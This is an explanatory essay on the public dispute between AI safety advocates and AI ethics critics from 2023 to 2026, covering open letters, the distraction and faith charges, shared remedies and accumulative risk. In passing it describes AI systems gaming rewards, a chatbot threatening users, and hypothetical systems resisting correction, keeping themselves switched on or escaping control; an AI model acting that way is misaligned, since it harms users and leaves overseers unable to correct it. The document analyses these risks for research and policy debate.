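# Present and future AI harms as one cause: how AI safety advocates answered ethics critics, and how the critics replied

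## The two camps and the charge that extinction fears are a distracting faith

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and campaigners who try to limit the harm done by artificial intelligence. The safety camp worries mainly about catastrophic or uncontrollable outcomes from advanced AI. The most extreme of these is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The ethics camp works mainly on discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and other harms from AI already in use.

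AI safety advocates and AI ethics critics have quarrelled in public since 2023. The critics charge that fear of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and some add that the fear works like a religion. Many safety advocates answer that the two concerns support each other, and they have offered alliances on that basis. Judging how the offer fared requires being clear about what the critics alleged and what would count as accepting it.

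### Two research traditions

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety camp to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the central worry. People find it hard to state exactly what they want a machine to do. A capable machine has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help it reach almost any goal. If it were also far cleverer than its makers, they might be unable to correct it. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into engineering questions. One is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task.

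The ethics camp draws on critical theory and the social study of science and technology. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and historical inequities that an AI system reproduces at scale. When safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI do what people want, ethics researchers ask which people they mean.

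The two groups also publish in different places. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from both fields. They took the ethics papers from the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both running since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts, so they had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individuals. Facial recognition, racial disparity and the lack of any appeal against automated decisions appeared only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks appeared only in the safety papers.

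Funding is a source of tension between the camps. Part of the safety camp's money comes from technology fortunes and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out through reasoning and evidence how to do the most good. The Musk Foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit prominent in the safety camp, and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. On the ethics side, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that many people who made a career of studying algorithmic harm struggled to attract funds, and that some suffered professionally for raising the subject. Some safety advocates dispute that there is a funding imbalance. Companies employ people from both camps.

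The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" don't describe the two camps well. Bristow and colleagues point out that concern for distant generations is itself a position in ethics, and that a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it misjudges. "Near-term" and "long-term" don't fit any better. Discrimination will not go away soon, and Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, objects to calling an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

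Individuals also cross between the camps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the 2026 study of the divide, signed the best-known public warning about extinction, and so did Marian Rogers Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI. Other groups belong to neither camp, the loudest being accelerationists, who want AI built fast and without regulation. The two names are still useful for describing a dispute in which people do take sides, as long as nobody infers an individual's opinions from them.

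### How the quarrel became public in 2023

There was friction between the camps before 2023, but the texts that made it public appeared that spring, when GPT-4 was the newest model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The terms of the argument have changed little since then.

The first text was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted watermarks for synthetic media, an auditing system and liability for harm. Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter,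 which had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

The letter's first footnote listed research on the risks of AI, beginning with a paper from the ethics camp, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had published this critique of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, at FAccT in 2021. The four wanted no part in the campaign. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

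Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded jointly on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They traced the hypothetical dangers to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and called it a "dangerous ideology". They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. That was too sweeping, because the signatories had raised machine-made propaganda and asked for watermarks against it. But the objection was accurate about worker exploitation and data theft, which the letter does not mention.

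The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another of the most cited scientists in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but nobody signed the press release. The executives' signatures added to the suspicion of critics such as Gebru, who distrusted warnings from people with heavy investments in the technology.

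Within weeks the ethics camp issued its own statement, in which the executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 members of its community urged policymakers to use the tools that years of research on AI harms had already produced. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. By August writers such as Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, were arguing that work on present harms and work on future catastrophe support each other and need not compete.

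Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Bristow and colleagues, however, record people in the safety camp dismissing the ethics camp's concerns as "pet issues" or as a fight over status.

### Distraction and faith

In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned readers against science fiction "dressed up as science" and, in the same sentence, urged them to focus on today's problems. They were making two separate criticisms, that the fear of extinction may have no scientific basis and that attention is going to the wrong problems.

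The distraction charge is the causal claim that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms. *Nature* proposed two mechanisms in its June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. In their reconstruction of the argument, the philosophers Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, add a third mechanism, that political leaders write laws for future systems and neglect existing ones. Scholars were still making the charge in 2025, when *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* described extinction scenarios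 as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones.

The faith charge is that belief in existential risk from AI works like a religion or cult and does not rest on evidence. It is about the grounds for the belief, not its effect on funding. In an interview for Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres compares the hoped-for moment when AI overtakes human intelligence to the Rapture, and visions of an AI apocalypse to the last judgment. Torres counts both the people who fear superintelligence and the people who long for it as believers in one "secular religion", which is the argument behind the acronym TESCREAL. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the phrase "cult of AI" mainly for the billionaires building the technology.

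If the comparison to religion holds, it matters politically. Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025) argues that in a democracy, reasons that rest on a religious tradition others do not share can lack political legitimacy, and that a debate about AI rules may look secular even though its underlying logic is not.

People can make either charge without the other. In April 2026, after an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Andreessen is a techno-optimist who sides with the accelerationists, and he was not calling for more attention to biased algorithms. The mechanisms in Nature's editorial could operate even if the danger of extinction were real, because a sound warning can still start an arms race or crowd out other issues.

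Answering one charge may therefore leave the other unanswered. If the ethics camp's funding and press coverage had grown every year since 2023, that would count heavily against the distraction charge. It still wouldn't show that extinction is more than "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, put it. Strong evidence that advanced AI could escape control would answer Whittaker's objection, but it wouldn't settle who paid for the research. Similarly, if a safety group joined an alliance and spent a year lobbying for a law against deepfakes, that would show some attention to present harms without adding evidence for the group's fears about extinction.

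The two questions are connected when someone has to decide what to do. Häggström argues that if the risk is imaginary, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, and that if it is real, attempts to silence discussion of it are misguided. Diverting even a little money to an imaginary risk would be wasteful, while diverting some to a real one might be justified, though how much would remain an open question.

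### What counts as a returned offer

Safety advocates who take up present harms invite suspicion of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover without meaningfully changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. Co-optation here includes borrowing another group's names as well as its causes. Reciprocation means that the other party returns the offer by adding its signature, working alongside the advocates, spending money or making concessions.

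A four-step scale of reciprocation, ordered by how much a group gives up at each step, is enough to compare the alliances of 2023 to 2026.

1. A public endorsement. One group praises the other's cause or backs its proposal. This costs a sentence and needs no contact between the two, and the group may have favoured the proposal all along.
2. A joint signature. Now the group's name stands beside the other's under a text that both must answer for, and its own supporters can object to the company it keeps. A signature still binds no one to act. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.
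3. Shared work or money. Staff time and budgets run out, so a month on the partner's problem is a month lost to one's own, and working together exposes each side to the other's scrutiny. A rich group can pay from its surplus, however, and a funder may acquire influence over the people it funds.
4. A concession on one's own priorities. The group drops a demand, accepts a bill without the clause it most wanted, or admits something that weakens its case. Co-optation by definition leaves priorities unchanged, so a real concession is the one step that rules it out.

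According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in the ethics camp would like safety advocates to concede that talk of existential risk, whether or not the risk is real, benefits technology companies and so helps to enable the harm those companies do. The ethics camp could concede in turn that research on loss of control deserves some share of scarce funds.

The steps rank evidence of good faith, not usefulness. A joint signature that helps pass a bill can do more good than a concession nobody notices, and two groups may work together for years out of self-interest. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply of March 2023 reaches the first step on a few points. Although Gebru and colleagues wrote it to reject the letter, they endorsed watermarking and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

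## The safety advocates' case that present and future harms belong together

Safety advocates usually answer the distraction charge with the both-and message, which combines three arguments. They argue that present and future harms have the same causes, that the same laws would reduce both, and that present harms can build up into an existential catastrophe. People often treat these as one argument, although each could be true while the other two were false. For example, one law can reduce two harms that have nothing else in common, and a harm can lead to a catastrophe that calls for quite different laws.

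### The same causes

Brauner and Chan volunteered to help draft the extinction statement of May 2023 and gather signatures for it. Critics most often told them that the statement distracted people from harms already under way. They replied in August that present harms and the risk of extinction "share a common core", and they named two causes.

One reason safety advocates give for treating present and future harms together is technical: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do exactly what their makers intend. Their example is an American health-care program meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The program used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, but because of institutional racism, less money had been spent on Black patients. Such a program can discriminate without anyone intending it, because when two patients are equally ill, the one on whom hospitals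 have spent less gets a lower score and waits longer for help.

The program did estimate costs, but costs were the wrong target. Safety researchers fear the same mistake in far more capable machines. Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and signed the extinction statement, gave an example in Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). An engineer who wants a robot to jump rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground, and the robot fetches a ladder. Niekum placed the false arrests of Black people after facial recognition errors on the same "spectrum" as the greater risks of more capable systems. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell also traced a harm of social media to a badly chosen target. Companies train recommender systems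 to maximise clicks, and simulations suggest that the systems do this by gradually changing users until their choices are easier to predict.

The other cause Brauner and Chan identify is competition without accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration replaced human judgment with AI risk profiles to be more efficient. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, demanded large repayments and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressure to make organisations hand over more and more work to AI systems, until those systems control much of a society's production, management and military force. If the systems' goals then diverged from people's, humanity could be marginalised or go extinct.

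These examples support the argument only in part. A tax authority has no competitors, so the Dutch scandal illustrates weak accountability but not a race. The risk profiles may also have done what officials wanted. If an agency sets out to catch fraud cheaply, families can suffer from that aim as well as from errors in carrying it out. Much of what the ethics camp studies is harm from systems that work as their users intend, as when a government tracks dissidents with facial recognition or a man makes a deepfake of a former girlfriend.

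Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the extinction statement on the day it appeared, arguing in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) comes closer to this view than Brauner and Chan did, because it treats concentrated power as a danger in its own right. The institute opposes mass surveillance by governments, monopolies by AI companies and AI that gains power at humanity's expense. It argues that an AI able to run much of an economy for its owners could also run it without them.

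However, the extinction argument assumes that a future system would both have a badly chosen target and be capable enough to resist correction. A biased algorithm is no evidence of that capability. Once someone found the flaw in the health-care program, its makers could choose another target, and the program could not stop them.

Even if present and future AI harms had exactly the same causes, that would not settle what to do first. Brauner and Chan compare AI with climate change, where societies have to deal with air pollution and present disasters while trying to prevent worse weather later. The comparison also shows the argument's limits. Burning coal causes both soot and warming, but a chimney filter catches the soot and lets the carbon dioxide through, while a sea wall does not reduce air pollution. Harms with a shared cause become a shared priority only if people can address the cause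 itself, for instance by closing the power station.

Much of the work on AI harms addresses either present or future harms, but not both. For example, a lawyer who helps wrongly accused families get their money back does not make future systems more controllable, and a researcher who tests whether a model would resist a shutdown does not help those families. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

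Critics of the extinction statement also accepted the connection but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued in the magazine Noema that attention to surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI would help to avert long-term existential risks too. If they are right, a government could reduce these risks even if it ignored talk of extinction.

### The same remedies

The case for joint action is stronger if a single law reduces both present and future harms, whatever their causes. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* publicly endorses three measures on this ground. The one-page document dates from when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Two of the measures come from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, a research group on the ethics side.

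Legal liability would prevent developers of general-purpose AI from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to the firms that build on their models. The center expects liability to bring redress for misinformation and algorithmic bias now, and to make companies prioritize safety in future. Liability deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. It could help prevent the worst outcomes only indirectly, by making companies more careful after smaller accidents.

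AI Now also wanted regulators to scrutinise general-purpose AI throughout the product cycle, so that developers answer for their data and design choices. The center argues that rules on training data can address present harms by countering bias and stopping companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. It hopes the same rules will reduce future harms by helping to prevent misspecified goals and slowing the "dangerous pace" of research on AI capabilities. But one aim can be achieved without the other. An illustrator who wants payment for her drawings may not mind how fast the research goes, and a company rich enough to buy licences might barely slow down.

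Well-sourced data may still give a model unsafe goals. Russell told the senators that language models learn by imitating human writing, and that people write to persuade, to sell or to win office. A model could pick up such aims even from text that is balanced and fully paid for.

The center took the idea of human oversight from the draft AI Act, which means that a person can step in and override an automated decision. This closely fits the Dutch scandal, where the tax authority had replaced human judgment. The center adds that people who keep overseeing a hazardous system can detect the danger and disable the system before it does harm. This is plausible for a system that makes mistakes, but less so for one that can keep itself switched on, because an override meant to preserve human control works only if people still have that control.

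On 25 October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a movement of nearly 900 young people, sent eight members of Congress a joint letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They rejected the "false choice" between addressing documented present harms and possible future catastrophes. They also made their own proposals, asking for a licensing regime, international rules and wider participation in policymaking.

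A new body similar to the US road safety agency would run the tiered federal licensing regime. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without showing that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Licensing would apply to both kinds of harm, because a refusal would keep a product off the market whatever was wrong with it. Russell had called for the same sanction in both cases in July, when he told the senators that systems could not stay on the market if they defamed real people or gave guidance on biological weapons.

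The two organisations nevertheless wanted the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The health-care program and the Dutch risk profiles were narrow systems. They might have needed a licence as high-risk uses, but would probably have faced a lighter examination than a leading chatbot. Licensing at deployment also comes too late for a system that escapes control during training.

The international rules would include China and the countries that build no advanced AI but bear its risks. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute justified the rules by calling AI harms "borderless", without distinguishing present harms from future ones. Some harms are more borderless than others. The Dutch parliament can stop a tax office from profiling families without consulting anyone abroad, but a country that halts a dangerous AI project alone may only fall behind its competitors. A treaty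 would therefore do more against catastrophe than against discrimination, though it might help countries that depend on foreign systems and have no power over the companies that make them.

Wider participation in decisions about AI suits concerns about present and future harms about equally. The two organisations wanted civil society, academics and the public to have more influence and industry to have less. Brauner and Chan had already objected that people on welfare had little say when governments automated the welfare system, and that private companies decide which risks are acceptable. But participation is only a way of making decisions, and the public might decide that bias matters far more than extinction, or the reverse.

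The Future of Life Institute's 2023 paper *Policymaking In The Pause* makes seven recommendations. Third-party audits, liability and national AI agencies could help with both present and future harms. But limits on access to computing power and measures against leaked models mainly help to contain very capable systems, and standards for identifying AI-generated content mainly protect people whom deepfakes deceive now.

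Auditing AI for present harms and auditing it for future ones are different jobs. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, as Brauner and Chan point out, and might one day catch a system that subverts human control or copies itself. To find bias, an auditor can compare error rates across groups of people. To find a system that would subvert control, an auditor has to work out how it would behave in a situation too dangerous to create. Both auditors need the same legal right of access, so campaigners have good reason to fight for it together, but the audits themselves need separate staff, tests and money.

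### From present harms to catastrophe

If present harms can lead to catastrophe, people who fear extinction have their own reason to reduce them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made this case in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which they presented at one of the ethics camp's conferences before the quarrel of 2023. They borrowed the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one, though it may not destroy humanity by itself. War between great powers is a common example, since it could push states to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons.

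Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described several ways that AI that already existed, without matching human abilities, could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Social media companies train their systems to hold attention, which favours angry and misleading posts. People grow more polarised and trust institutions less, so fewer of them follow health advice or accept a vaccine when a deadly pandemic arrives. Rivalry between states over AI can divert resources from other dangers and raise the chance of nuclear war. AI surveillance can help a repressive government make itself permanent, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition because humanity would lose its long-term potential.

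Their diagram of the paths contains no probabilities, and they call any comparison of magnitudes based on it "speculative at best". Their provisional ranking would still disappoint many people in the ethics camp. They rank tension between states as especially important because it affects five of the six sources of risk. AI's effect on relations between states and citizens, which they discuss mainly as surveillance, seems "of less concern" because it affects only one. None of the seven kinds of causal link in the diagram is about discrimination.

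Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the stronger claim that present harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. Most discussion assumes a decisive risk, an abrupt large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The paper contrasts this with an accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh is arguing against a separation between present harms and existential risk that prominent figures had taken for granted. In a 2023 CNN interview, for example, Hinton said Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious".

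Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe the build-up.

1. A local disturbance occurs, such as a fault in one AI model.
2. It spreads to other systems that depend on the model.
3. It grows, because those systems build on the wrong output or feed it back to where it came from.
4. At a critical threshold, one more small shock changes the state of the whole, as a glass shatters under rising pressure.

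In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence starts this process and reaches every part of society quickly. In an accumulative one, many ordinary AI systems each damage a different part of society, and the damage interacts.

In a thought experiment set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals break in through household devices, and surveillance is everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out, disinformation hinders every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

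Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel everywhere, but the world recovered from it, and the scenario has to rule out recovery. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations, so the hypothesis still lacks the tests that could support it.

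The scenario also gives some present harms much more weight than others, and Kasirzadeh notes that not all present harms have existential implications. Its picture of 2040 includes discriminatory profiling, but the collapse comes about through cyberattacks, markets and disinformation. It could happen in much the same way if every algorithm treated Black and white people alike. Someone who opposed biased algorithms only because of this argument would therefore have little reason to keep opposing them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this problem by counting the contribution to existential risk "over and above" the harm that people already suffer.

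Kasirzadeh's argument, if correct, weakens the claim that one set of laws would serve both purposes. Kasirzadeh recommends managing decisive risks through central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for developers. A network of bodies would handle accumulative risks, each watching one sector and sharing data, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole system. A government could do both, and Kasirzadeh proposes combining them, but they are separate programmes. Kasirzadeh also wants research on how social harms compound to receive as much attention as research on superintelligence, which would be a real change of priorities for the safety camp.

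*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which presents incremental AI development as a source of existential risk, cites the accumulative hypothesis and identifies Bostrom as a forerunner. In 2002 he described how near-term choices might start a slow erosion of human values, so the idea has a precedent in the safety camp. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the hypothesis to workers, arguing that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarise societies and lead to catastrophe.

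*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adopts the idea that AI harms accumulate without relying on the claim that they end in collapse. It argues that the slow effects of everyday AI use, such as growing reliance on chatbots and entrenched bias in institutions, deserve sustained attention just as existential risks do, so nobody has to show that these effects lead to extinction. It also repeats a mild form of the distraction charge, suggesting that gradual harms may get less attention because a single catastrophe is easier to imagine.

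### What the message answers and what it leaves open

The best reply to the distraction charge is that some remedies reduce both present and future harms. If a liability law or a right of access for auditors does this, a politician who votes for it out of fear of extinction also protects people from biased decisions. The charge is still strong where the remedies differ and money is short. The argument also doesn't show whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, which only experiments on attention can test.

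The message is a weak reply to the charge that belief in existential risk is a matter of faith, because caring about bias is not evidence that extinction is likely. Swoboda and colleagues recount that at a conference in June 2023, Gebru questioned how far worries about existential risk deserve serious attention. An offer to work together on bias does not address that question.

To argue that the danger is real, Brauner and Chan turn from the Dutch families to forecasts. They point out that companies were putting money and talent into AI, that more computing power had reliably produced more capable systems, and that Hinton expected AI to surpass human abilities broadly within five to 20 years. These reasons bear on whether the danger is real, and a critic can dispute them. But they would be just as strong or weak if no algorithm had ever discriminated against anyone. The comparison with climate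 change does not help here, because climate scientists can measure the warming they project into the future.

Two parts of the message go a little way toward answering the charge that belief in extinction risk is a matter of faith. The health-care program shows that skilled people already give machines the wrong target, which is one premise of the extinction argument. The accumulative hypothesis also doesn't depend on superintelligence, the idea that most invites comparison with religion. A critic who dismisses superintelligence can still accept that deepfakes and cyberattacks weaken a society, but the claim that such damage could lead to permanent collapse rests for now on a thought experiment. The critics' case needs work too, since Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly publications that rigorously develop the position against existential risk.

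### The message in 2025 and 2026

In their more recent campaigns, the safety organisations put less effort into arguing that the two concerns are compatible and often just present them together. The Center for AI Safety describes its aim as reducing "societal-scale" risks, a term broad enough to cover both. In October 2025 it published the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much paid remote work AI can do. The best AI agent at the time completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported this result alongside the Future of Life Institute's new call to prohibit superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signatures by then.

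That call is for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It does not mention present harms, but some signatories did. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI also needs to "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies".

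In 2026 the Future of Life Institute led with present harms. Its *FLI Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026) announced advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina under the name "Protect What's Human". The advertisements argue for regulation by pointing to children, privacy, jobs and health care. In polling for the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026), 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77 per cent that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Both principles are popular, but the figures do not show whether people see them as connected.

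Safety advocates have also changed their explanation of what connects the harms. In 2023 Brauner and Chan blamed unreliable design and weak accountability. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) blames a "race to replace" people, which begins with caregivers and workers and may end with humanity. People without technical knowledge will understand that more quickly than goal misspecification. The declaration also gives children and jobs the prominence that biased algorithms had in the articles and letters of 2023.

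The institute has kept its main demand. *Our Position on AI* asked for a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years, and the 2025 call sets no end date. But the institute has also committed resources to present harms. The advertising campaign may cost up to $8 million, and in March 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Media Room* announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions. Spending on that scale is more than rhetorical cover, though it has not required the institute to give up anything it wanted.

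## Critics who reject the offer

Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, says colleagues in Washington's progressive non-profits want to work with people who fear extinction from AI and persuade them to care just as much about racism and poverty. These colleagues argue that the same policies would serve both aims. "That's not possible, because the X-risk thing is made up," Maréchal said on a podcast in May 2026. The hosts, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, agreed (Bender and Hanna, 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*). Bender is a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded.

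Maréchal's reason is not enough to justify rejecting the offer, since a liability law would help victims of bias whatever its supporters believed about superintelligence. But critics have better reasons, which concern the history of the two camps, how safety advocates rank harms, the ideas behind the safety movement and the companies that profit from its warnings.

### No union to restore

In July 2023, after two journalists asked about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, Bender published an essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". In the opening passage, which the website OODA Loop reprinted, she objected that a schism divides something that was once whole, and that these two groups had never been a single group.

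Calling the disagreement a split implies that the two groups were once united, so whoever refuses to reconcile looks stubborn and has to explain why. If they were never united, neither group owes the other a reconciliation. Bender also rejected the idea of a debate between two equal sides, because she saw "fantasies" of all-powerful machines on one side and research into actual harms on the other.

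Bender has since gone further and questioned whether there is a single subject to unite around. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Bender likes to replace it with "mathy maths" or the acronym SALAMI. Few people would ask whether something called SALAMI understands anything. If she is right, a welfare algorithm, a chatbot and an imagined superintelligence may share little more than a label, and the claim that their harms have the same causes is much less convincing.

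Bender is mostly right about the history. The two traditions have different founders, methods and places to publish. There is some overlap, since Bristow and colleagues call the camps "two overlapping communities", and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took their work on existential risk to an ethics conference before the quarrel. But that overlap isn't evidence that the two were once united.

The offer doesn't depend on a shared past, however, because groups that were never united often form coalitions. A cause doesn't need a precise technical category either, since one traffic code covers both bicycles and lorries. Bender's objection shows that nobody has a duty to reunite, but it doesn't settle whether working together would be useful.

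### When extinction outranks everything else

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks from AI seriously but doubts that an alliance could be equal. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) grant that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They argue that this "breaks down" once people treat existential risk as categorically more important than present harm.

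These critics object to the expected-value calculation, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome would be by the chance that it happens. Suppose a foundation has one grant to give. A hospital group would use it to correct a program that passes over sick patients, and would certainly save 10,000 lives. A laboratory would use it for research on controlling AI. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the research would remove one ten-thousandth of that danger, the research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive today, that would save 8,000 lives on average. The calculation therefore favours the hospital group.

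If the calculation also includes a trillion people who might live in future if humanity survives, the same research saves about a million lives on average, and the hospital group would have to save a hundred times as many patients to match it. Some estimates of the future population are far larger, including one of 10 to the power of 58 that Bender ridicules. With that many people counted, the research would outweigh a project that saved everyone now alive, even if the research had a trillionth of the effect. No evidence about hospitals could change that result, which is what Loi and colleagues mean by "one framework is designed to override the other".

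Many safety advocates reply that their case doesn't depend on future generations, because they expect the danger within their own lifetimes. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. The AI researcher David Krueger told a panel in Washington in spring 2026 that superintelligence might take a couple of years, or perhaps five, and that he would be surprised if it took 20. At a 10 per cent risk, the foundation would still choose the research grant even if it counted only people alive today.

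| People counted | Chance of extinction | Lives saved on average by the research | Lives saved by the hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive now | 1% | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| The same, plus a trillion in future | 1% | about 1 million | 10,000 |
| 8 billion alive now | 10% | 80,000 | 10,000 |

This reply rebuts the claim that fear of extinction rests on longtermism. It also makes negotiation possible, because the ranking now depends on facts that people can dispute. If the research removed only one hundred-thousandth of the danger, for example, it would save 8,000 lives on average and the hospital group would rank first again. But the reply doesn't guarantee present harms equal priority. An ethics researcher who joins the alliance should expect that someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and thinks the research works will still put extinction first most of the time.

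Loi and colleagues also distrust the probabilities. Nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence like a coin toss, so a survey of experts collects personal judgments, and Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgment. However, governments have to decide about unprecedented dangers too, and a government that ignores a danger because nobody can measure its probability is in effect treating that probability as close to zero.

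Their objection about rights is harder to answer, because it applies however likely a catastrophe is. If a tax office wrongly accuses a family of fraud, the family has a claim against the state, and a larger risk elsewhere does not weaken that claim. Cost-benefit analysis can include such a claim only if someone quantifies it. But rights do not determine how a foundation should divide its research budget, and the people who would die in a catastrophe have rights too. A safety group could treat certain protections as a fixed minimum without changing its forecast.

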